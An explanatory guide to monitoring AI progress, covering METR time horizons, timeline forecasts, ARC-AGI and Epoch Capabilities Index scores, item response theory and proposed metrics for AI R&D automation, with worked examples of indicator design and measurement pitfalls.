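# Tracking AI Progress and Its Effects on Society: Indicators, Expert Surveys and Horizon Scanning

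## What it means to track AI, and what it is for

Tracking AI means recording, at intervals and by the same method each time, what AI systems can do, who uses them, and how workplaces, laws and public bodies change as a result. Government institutes, non-profits, statistical offices and AI companies all do some of this work. Tracking helps governments make decisions, as inflation figures already do. Ministries that set safety rules, plan retraining or fund research have to act before anyone knows where AI will end up, and they can act better if they know which way things are moving and how quickly.

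*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) distinguishes measurement from monitoring, which people often confuse. Measurement gathers information to reduce uncertainty about something, and monitoring repeats the measurement over time to show change. For example, an evaluator who tests one model's coding skill is measuring, and one who gives every major model the same coding tasks for three years is monitoring.

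### A direction and a date

Questions about AI progress can concern a direction, such as "How fast are AI systems improving at software work, and is that changing?", or the date of a milestone, such as "When will AI replace programmers?" The same evidence bears on both, but answering the second question takes much more than evidence.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, answers the first question with a measure it calls the time horizon. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on each task, fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the first GPT-4 model at about 3.5 minutes and Claude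 Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 320 minutes. The horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Models were therefore improving fast and at an increasing pace, a conclusion that doesn't depend on any view about the future of programming jobs.

To date the milestone, forecasters first have to define it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) use the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. They then have to decide how long a time horizon would be enough, and whether the trend will hold, speed up or slow down before then. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because of how impressive one new model was. If the horizon doubles every four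 months, as Kokotajlo estimates, that change makes the date earlier by about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. Along with new data and a shorter assumed doubling time, it helped move Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid 2028.

The same forecasters acknowledge that this link is weak. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a more demanding milestone, an AI that could replace a company's human researchers, would arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasters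 should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but an agency that had built its plans around the previous forecast would have had to redo them.

Extending a trend by even a few months is also forecasting. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the prediction much too conservative.

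The direction itself is also subject to error, and some parts of it are firmer than others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's numbers to allow for uncertainty in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because a mistake that stretches all the human times in the same proportion raises the whole line without changing its slope. Changing the tasks affected the doubling time more. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for older models dropped and those for recent ones rose.

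### Three layers

Tracking AI means following three layers: capability, use, and effects on society. These match the three stages that a new ability passes through in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later it becomes part of products and workflows that many people use. Later still it begins to affect productivity, jobs or national security on a measurable scale.

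The layers change at different speeds because each requires different people to act. One company can produce a new capability by training one model. Use depends on thousands of managers buying the product, getting legal approval and fitting it into existing work. Effects come only after organisations have reorganised around it, and statisticians need more time to detect them. When American manufacturing adopted electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming the same delay for AI. Software reaches users over the internet almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment.

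In many public arguments about AI, people are discussing different layers. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. Which layer deserves most attention depends on the decision being made. A dangerous capability can do harm before many people have it, so safety measures have to respond to capability. Sarma and colleagues think labour and education policy can respond to observed economic effects, which leave more time to adjust.

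### The questions a monitor answers

A monitor should be able to answer the first four of these questions for any layer. Answering the fifth means comparing one layer with another.

- *Level: where do things stand?* In January 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729.
- *Rate: how fast are they moving?* A doubling time of *d* days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year. At 196 days that is about 3.6; at 131 days, about 6.9.
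- *Change of rate: is the movement speeding up or slowing down?* METR's doubling time since 2024, 89 days, would mean growth by a factor of about 17 in a year.
- *Spread: how much do groups differ?* As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 60% of large software firms use AI coding agents and 20% of small ones do. If one firm in eight is large, the overall figure is 25%, and it hides a threefold difference.
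- *Gaps between layers: does a gain in one show up in the next?*

The last question is often the hardest to answer because the figures being compared rarely measure the same thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated time horizons with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI in their own research work. The estimates were based on scores from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many standard tests. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap comes from definitions, since METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and real research has neither. Still, anyone who tracked only the tests would badly overstate how much work companies can hand over to AI.

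### The basic terms

An *indicator* is a quantity or rating, such as METR's time horizon, that someone records repeatedly in the same way because it stands for something they want to know. Most indicators are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for something nobody can measure directly. The computing power used to train a model, for instance, is a proxy for how capable the model will be. It is also a *leading indicator*, meaning that it moves before the change of interest, while productivity statistics are *lagging indicators*, which move afterwards. Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant leading indicator of sudden jumps in capability to be how much AI is speeding up AI research.

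*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what people say it captures. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any job. The human completion times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. And most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

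The time-horizon scale can mislead, as can its label. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 may have come from progress through this easier range.

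A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Saturation* occurs when the best systems score too high for the benchmark to distinguish between them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. The 12-hour estimate that surprised Cotra had a wide confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do all but a few of the tasks. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

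*Contamination* means that test answers have leaked into a model's training data. If someone posts exam questions with solutions on a public website and a developer later trains on that site, the model may recall the answers without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Testers guard against this by keeping tasks secret. For its private tasks, METR uses only providers that retain no data.

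*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a regulator places extra duties on any model trained with more than a given amount of computing power, developers have a reason to stay just below that threshold, and training compute becomes a worse guide to which models are powerful. Unlike contamination, which can be accidental, Goodhart's law works through incentives, so the distortion grows as more people pay attention to the measure.

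### Where the practice came from

Researchers were counting papers and comparing benchmark scores well before 2021, when Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Clark, at Anthropic, argued that governments should do such work themselves, continuously. Facial recognition and doctored video had caught governments unprepared, they wrote, although both had been in development for more than a decade. They thought calling in experts after each surprise was too slow. They wanted governments to test deployed systems for harms such as bias, to follow research through publications and benchmarks, and to track inputs such as computing power and data, which may give earlier warning.

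Whittlestone and Clark also warned that such a scheme could fail if the measurement office produced figures no policymaker needed. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy question that some department had already asked. They predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of oversight, the gap in knowledge between state and industry would widen, and private interests would fund monitoring that suited them.

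*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a report by Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, covers seven tracking initiatives, including the annual Stanford AI Index, Epoch AI's database of large models and a public database of AI incidents. Annual reports went out of date quickly. The incident database relied on news and user reports, which are more likely to cover spectacular failures than small, common ones. Epoch AI depended on what developers chose to publish, and OpenAI had just declined to disclose the size or training compute of GPT-4.

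The two proposals differ on access to company data. Whittlestone and Clark did not want governments to seek more corporate information than an ordinary customer could get. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought only government could fill the gaps, by requiring companies to file standard reports and, if necessary, imposing a legal duty to disclose. It also recommended that the British government ask to be told when leading companies begin large training runs. GPT-4 is a good argument for the Institute's position, because however much customers used the model, they could not learn how OpenAI had made it.

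### Who does the work in 2026, and what each can see

No organisation sees all three layers. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces who holds which information once a model is in use, and the company rows of the table follow that account.

| Who | Examples | What they can see | What they mostly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
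| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Capabilities, including those of some unreleased models that companies let them test | Everyday use, and whatever companies withhold |
| Non-profits and universities | METR, Epoch AI, the Forecasting Research Institute with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Public models, published data, expert opinion | Internal models and usage records, unless a company opens them |
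| Statistical offices | US Census Bureau, UK Office for National Statistics | Use and employment across the economy, including firms without AI | Capability, and what people do with AI in detail |
| International bodies | OECD, European Commission's Joint Research Centre | Policies and comparisons between countries | Recent change, where national data arrive late |
| Companies that host models | Microsoft, for models on its cloud | Volume of use, potentially by sector and region | What happens after the answer leaves the system |
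| Companies that make applications | Duolingo | What their own users do | Use of anyone else's product |

Some firms fill several roles. OpenAI develops, hosts and sells ChatGPT, so it sees more of the chain than any outsider. When a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the hardware can run the model privately, and that use is hard for anyone to count.

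Statistical offices have legal powers that the others lack. In Britain, the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys. The government institutes had only voluntary agreements with developers when Stein and colleagues wrote. Non-profits also depend on developers' goodwill, and a company can attach conditions to the access it gives. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

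## Choosing what to watch and defining each indicator

A team that sets up AI monitoring would do better to begin with a decision someone has to make than with the figures others already publish, because the decision determines which figures the team needs and how big a change would matter. For example, a government might be deciding whether to require AI companies to report on *AI R&D automation*, the use of AI to develop AI.

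1. *Start from a decision or a disputed question.* The decision is whether to impose the reporting duty, and it depends partly on how far the automation has gone.
2. *Name the thing to be known.* Here it is the share of AI research work that AI does. If the team writes this down in plain words before looking at any data, it can see later what its chosen figure leaves out.
3. *Choose a proxy.* Nobody can observe that share directly, since research doesn't come in equal units. Spending on computing power, researchers' working hours and test scores can each stand in for part of it.
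4. *Fix the source, unit, population and frequency.* The team decides who will supply the figure, in what unit, for which companies or models, and how often. For a test score it also fixes the conditions of the test.
5. *Write down beforehand what a rise or a fall would mean, and what else could cause it.* Once a number has arrived, most people can find a reason why it supports what they already thought.

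Starting from a disputed question takes extra care, because an indicator can help settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different readings. Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND study, describe a dispute over whether larger versions of today's models would be enough to reach human-level AI. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so another rise would not help settle it. They disagree about whether the gains will carry over to tasks unlike anything in the training data, so a monitor should track performance on those tasks. The dispute over how quickly capable AI would change the economy is harder to test, because if national productivity figures show no effect, AI may be spreading slowly or its gains may be delayed, as electricity's were.

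### RAND's five domains

Sarma and colleagues turned these disputes into a table of things to watch, and the table here condenses theirs. Language models did the primary drafting of their report, and the researchers directed, fact-checked and revised it.

| Domain | What to monitor | Status, early 2026 | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) | Scores on tests that reward generalising over memorising | Expert level on some tests, well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Are current methods enough for genuine reasoning? |
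| R&D automation | Share of AI research tasks that AI largely does; its part in new research directions | Large reported productivity gains; humans still set strategy | Could AI-assisted research sharply speed up AI progress? |
| Economic utility | Productivity by skill level; adoption beyond pilots; national statistics | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics | How far does economic change trail capability? |
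| Compute investment | Cost of training runs; whether capability still grows with spending | Largest runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Does extra computing power bring diminishing returns? |
| Sensitive capabilities | Evaluations relevant to national security, such as cyberattack and biology | Broad knowledge, limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | When does knowledge become operational ability? |

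A monitoring team can use the table to complete the first three steps of the procedure, but the table gives no source, unit, population or frequency for its indicators. "Share of AI research tasks that AI largely does" doesn't specify whose tasks count, who counts them or how much of a task AI must do to qualify, so two agencies could follow the table and report different trends. The last column also names each question without specifying which reading would favour which side. The table works for structuring regular assessment, as Sarma and colleagues intended, but someone still has to write the definitions.

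### How quickly a reading ages

The first row soon went out of date. In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In December 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, listed 37.6% as the best score for a commercial model and 54% for the best system outsiders had built on one, so "well below" was fair then. On 12 February 2026, Google announced a verified score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think (9to5Google, 2026), but the RAND report still gave the older picture when it came out in March. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, lasted until September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on its top tier.

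ARC Prize released a successor, ARC-AGI-3, in March. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The scores below come from the ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and its running list, *Results*, except the ARC-AGI-2 score in the March row, which is the one from February.

| 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-2 score | Best ARC-AGI-3 score | Setup for ARC-AGI-3 |
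|---|---|---|---|
| March | 84.6% | 0.5% | Standard |
| 9 July | 92.5% | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | 92.5% | 30.2% | Standard |
| 2 September | 95.0% | 99.9% | Developer's own |
| 17 November | 95.8% | 100% | Developer's own |

ARC-AGI-3 looked far out of reach in March and was saturated by autumn. Progress was fast, but the ARC-AGI-3 column measures efficiency, so the rise in scores doesn't show a skill going from nothing to perfection. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides a human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it gets 1% for that level. A model that finished every level of every game with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25%.

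The human figure uses a different unit from the AI score. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games under the efficiency rule. The gap in March was still enormous, but smaller than a comparison of 100 with 0.5 suggests. RAND's phrase "expert level" is similarly awkward for ARC-AGI-2 because, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ordinary members of the public showed that its tasks were solvable.

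Test conditions matter just as much. In July's standard setup, the testing software deleted a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, as it does in its own products, its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the tests, then said that general settings open to every customer are acceptable but software built for the benchmark is not.

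ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on OpenAI's. Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The technology site TNW made this mistake in its launch coverage and acknowledged it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the standard setup alone, the score still rose sharply, from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. An analyst can't correct the series with a conversion factor, because OpenAI's settings multiplied Sol's score by about 2.9 and Astra's by 1.6, on different sets of games. When test conditions change, the sound approach is to run both the old and new conditions for a while and keep the results as separate series.

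Training on similar puzzles may also have raised the scores. The ARC-AGI-3 paper argues that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in the two earlier tests. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of such puzzles, check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. As evidence, the paper cites a Gemini 3 reasoning record in which the model used ARC's own number code for colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. This shows that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, many of which are public, but not how much of the score depended on them.

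A team that had written "training on lookalike puzzles" in its definition would have known to check the February result against a test in an unfamiliar format, such as ARC-AGI-3, which came out soon afterward. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The same model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. The squared score and the standard setup explain some of that drop, and the new games also require exploration, which the old puzzles did not. The gap was still a good reason in March to doubt that ARC-AGI-2 had settled the question in RAND's first row, though there was much less reason for doubt by September.

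### Fourteen metrics for AI R&D automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to usable definitions for one of RAND's domains. It proposes 14 metrics and explains what each measures, what a change could mean, how hard it is to collect, how commercially sensitive it is, and what could make it misleading. Five come from experiments on models, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily work, and four from companies' staffing, spending and rules. Together they cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people still understand and control the work. Ten relate at least partly to that control.

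Companies hold nearly all the data, and some of it, such as headcount and spending, is already in their accounts and personnel records. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the more sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that outsiders could estimate headcount and the use of computing power from public sources. Because a company that fears regulation has a reason to understate its automation, Chan and colleagues also want independent organisations to corroborate the figures.

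The *capital share* of AI R&D spending is among the easiest to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D costs × 100

Total costs include staff, computing power and everything else. The reasoning is that as AI takes over work from researchers, money should move from salaries to the computers that run the AI.

Higher prices for computing power can raise a company's capital share even when AI has not taken over more of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $3 billion on computing power for research, $1 billion on research staff, and nothing else. Its capital share is 75%. The next year it spends $8 billion on computing power and $1.6 billion on staff, and the share rises to 83%. If the price of computing power rose by two-thirds between the two years, the company bought only 60% more of it, the same percentage by which its spending on staff grew.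 At the old price, the computing power would have cost $4.8 billion, and the share would have stayed at 75% (4.8 ÷ 6.4).

Chan and colleagues point out that larger training runs or waste would have the same effect. If competition for researchers drove up their pay, the share would fall even as automation continued. Reporting the share at constant prices removes this effect of pay. Another of the 14 metrics, the distribution of computing power between uses, helps distinguish automation from larger training runs. If AI is doing more of the research, the company should be using more of its computing power to run models internally, especially compared with what it uses to serve customers.

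*Researchers' time allocation* measures the work more directly. Software, possibly with AI classifying what is on the screen, would record how many hours researchers spend on primary work, such as writing code, designing experiments and analysing results, and how many they spend directing AI systems, reviewing their output and fixing their mistakes. Chan and colleagues would count a large shift from primary work to AI interaction as strong evidence of automation. They want companies to report both the mean and the median, because the mean can hide differences between researchers. Suppose four researchers in a team of ten spend 60% of their time directing AI and the other six spend 5%. The mean is 27% and the median is 5%. A reader who saw only the mean might infer a moderate change across the whole team, although only four people have substantially changed how they work.

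Hours measure effort, though, and a researcher who spends an hour reviewing AI code may be working harder, or achieving less, than one who spends it writing code. The software also doesn't record ideas people have on the way home. A change in company priorities can shift the hours without any change in automation. Privacy may be the biggest obstacle, since few people want their employer to record their screen all day.

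*Evaluations on research tasks* are the most widely available of the three, because developers already publish many of them. SWE-bench uses real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, MLE-bench uses machine-learning competitions, RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering, and PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce published research from scratch. Where there is data on how long humans take to do the tasks, Chan and colleagues also want the time horizon at several success rates. They regard these evaluations as a leading indicator and many of their other metrics as lagging ones.

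Like METR's tasks, these tests are tidier than real research, so rising scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how close it is. Several tests are also open to contamination because they draw on public material, and a developer can leave out its weak results. Most of the tasks are software engineering, so they leave the choice of research ideas and much of safety research largely untested.

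Even accurate metrics could mislead people about the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues describe a company in which AI does almost everything, but one human task, such as setting the research direction, still limits progress. Automating that task could speed up progress enormously but would barely change the metrics.

### An indicator definition to copy

The form below follows the five steps and adds dated readings and a record of changes, which the ARC-AGI scores show are necessary. The sample entries are for the government in the opening example, and the reading is invented.

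| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision or question | Should AI companies have to report on AI R&D automation? |
| Thing to be known | The share of AI research work that AI does |
| Proxy | Capital share of AI R&D spending |
| Formula and unit | Compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D costs × 100, in percent, at current prices and at 2026 prices |
| Source | Company accounts, which firms submit in confidence |
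| Population | The six companies with the largest AI research budgets in 2026, each reported separately |
| Frequency | Every six months |
| Conditions to hold fixed | The tax definition of R&D; the same treatment of rented and owned chips |
| A rise would mean | AI may be doing more of the work |
| A fall would mean | Staff costs are outpacing computing costs; automation may have stalled |
| Other possible causes | Chip prices, larger training runs, waste, changes in pay |
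| Check against | Computing power by use; researchers' time; scores on research tasks |
| Latest reading and its date | 75%, first half of 2026 |
| Changes to the definition | Date, reason, and results from the period when both versions ran |
| Person responsible and next review | A named official; January 2027 |

The entry explaining what a fall in the indicator would mean is often the hardest to write. If nobody can write it, the team probably intends to treat every result as confirmation of what it already believes.

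Some signs of a bad indicator are visible before collection starts, and others only after a few readings:

- Opposite developments would move it the same way. Researcher headcount has this problem. It could fall because AI replaces people, but Chan and colleagues also expect human work to become more valuable until automation is complete, so rapid automation could equally well come with more hiring.
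- Nearly everything it measures sits at one end of the scale. In March, ARC-AGI-3 put four leading models between 0.1% and 0.5%, which was too narrow a range to rank them with any confidence.
- Its value depends heavily on settings that the published figure doesn't mention.
- The only people who can produce it benefit from a particular answer, and nobody else can check.
- It arrives too late for the decision. A yearly figure would have caught ARC-AGI-3 once near zero and once near 100%, with nothing in between.
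- No one can name a reading that would change what they do.

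## Building a capability trend from many short-lived tests

Tracking AI capability over several years requires combining tests that each cover only part of that time. Old benchmarks saturate, and almost every older model scores close to zero on new ones, so a test written for the models of 2026 can't show how much better the models of 2024 were than those of 2023.

The people who run a test may also have to correct it. Epoch AI audited its FrontierMath problems and fixed errors in a large share of them, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores from before and after such a correction belong in separate series, as they do when test conditions change.

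### One scale for tests of different difficulty

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Applied to AI, it gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty on the same scale, and it predicts the model's score from the distance between the two:

expected score = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, *b* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates models of similar ability. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

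As an illustration, take two tests with *a* = 1, an easy one of difficulty 0 and a hard one of difficulty 3.

| Ability of the model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. Someone who followed only the easy test would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, while someone who followed only the hard one would see scores almost triple before their growth slowed. Both tests are close to saturation by the last row, so the next model will need a third test.

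To put the tests on one scale, analysts need models that have taken more than one of them. Suppose an old model took only the easy test and scored 88%, while a new model took only the hard test and scored 73%. The old model is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty, and the new one is 1 unit above the hard test's. Analysts can't tell which model is better without knowing how far apart the two difficulties are. Suppose a third model took both tests and scored 95% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. It is about 3 units above the easy test's difficulty and level with the hard test's, so the hard test is about 3 units harder. The new model is therefore about 4 units above the easy test's difficulty, which makes it about 2 units better than the old one.

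Old and new models can be compared without taking the same test, as long as a chain of shared tests and models connects them. But every link adds error, and can add a lot when scores are near 0% or 100%. With *a* = 1, the difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of ability, and the difference between 98% and 99% to 0.7. One wrong answer in the key to a 100-question test would be enough to produce the larger error. A monitoring team should therefore run each new test on some older models before developers withdraw them and before the old tests saturate.

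### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this model to 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that describes the method, and some of the company's safety researchers worked on it, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their flattering results. It relies on the other two sources to limit this bias, since they report both good and bad scores.

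Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation:

1. *Select the models.* A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. If it qualifies, it keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.
2. *Fit everything together.* A Bayesian calculation estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes (the *a* in the formula) at once, along with how noisy each benchmark is. It uses only the scores, so a model's release date or training compute has no influence on its place.
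3. *Report a value and an interval.* The calculation produces a range of plausible abilities for each model. The ECI is the mean of that range, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.
4. *Rescale.* Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling every distance and halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore has to choose a starting point and a unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

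A benchmark's slope affects how long it stays useful. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its level, but it goes from too hard to too easy much sooner as models improve.

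The *frontier* means the most capable AI systems existing at a given time. Epoch AI traces it through the models that had the highest ECI when they came out. These values are a selection from the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026:

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | fixed |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
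| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra then took the lead with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places.

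The intervals are too wide to support some rankings. For example, Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but each has an interval about 6 points wide. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval only because Epoch AI fixed their values, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

A model's ECI can also change without anyone testing it again, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in. GPT-5.6 Sol had an ECI of 161.1 in the 1 September data and 162 in Lee's comparison with Astra.

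The method has changed as well. In March 2026 Epoch AI stopped listing a model's settings separately and began giving each model one score, based on its best result across settings, according to the news site Aigazine. GPT-5 mini scored 142.0 at medium reasoning effort in an Epoch AI table that still separated the settings, and it has a single score of 145.9 in the September data. Refitting may explain some of the difference, but the model itself did not improve. Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates the intervals. The September analysis used 500 bootstrap samples (refits to randomly resampled data), which the Bayesian calculation has since replaced.

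A team that relies on the ECI should save the full, dated table each time it takes a reading, and should never compare values from different editions. Epoch AI publishes its code, so a team with its own test results could run the calculation itself.

### What a point on the scale means

In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale, but the values mean nothing on their own. GPT-6 Astra's 166 is 11% more than GPT-5's 150 only because of the arbitrary values Epoch AI chose for its two anchors. If it had chosen 0 and 20, Astra would have 36 and GPT-5 would have 20, and every prediction would be the same. The scale also has no maximum and no point that marks human ability.

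The effect of an ECI point on a model's score depends on the benchmark. A model that scores 50% on ARC-AGI should score about 74% after gaining 5 ECI points, while one that scores 50% on WeirdML should reach about 60%. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points also corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI and exponential growth in hours can describe the same progress. The conversion is loose, because the frontier's gain of about 14 points a year since September 2024 would mean a doubling every 130 days, whereas METR measured 89 days from 2024.

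A model's general score can hide differences in how well it does in different fields. Epoch AI also calculates the index separately for mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics, meaning that it does as well there as expected of a model with a general score of 170. In software engineering it scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The general index ranks GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.1, but a labour ministry worried about programmers would have reversed that order.

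The ECI also inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can train for particular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest. Few benchmarks cover a long enough range of models to support a trend, and Epoch AI would like more benchmarks outside programming and mathematics. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI also gave six models real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

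### The time horizon, step by step

Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how AI models score on it. METR uses the same S-shaped curve but measures each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The result is in minutes and hours, which most readers find easier to picture than an index value.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. The current procedure, which METR describes on its results page, runs as follows:

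1. *Time people on the tasks.* The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of staff who checked the task.
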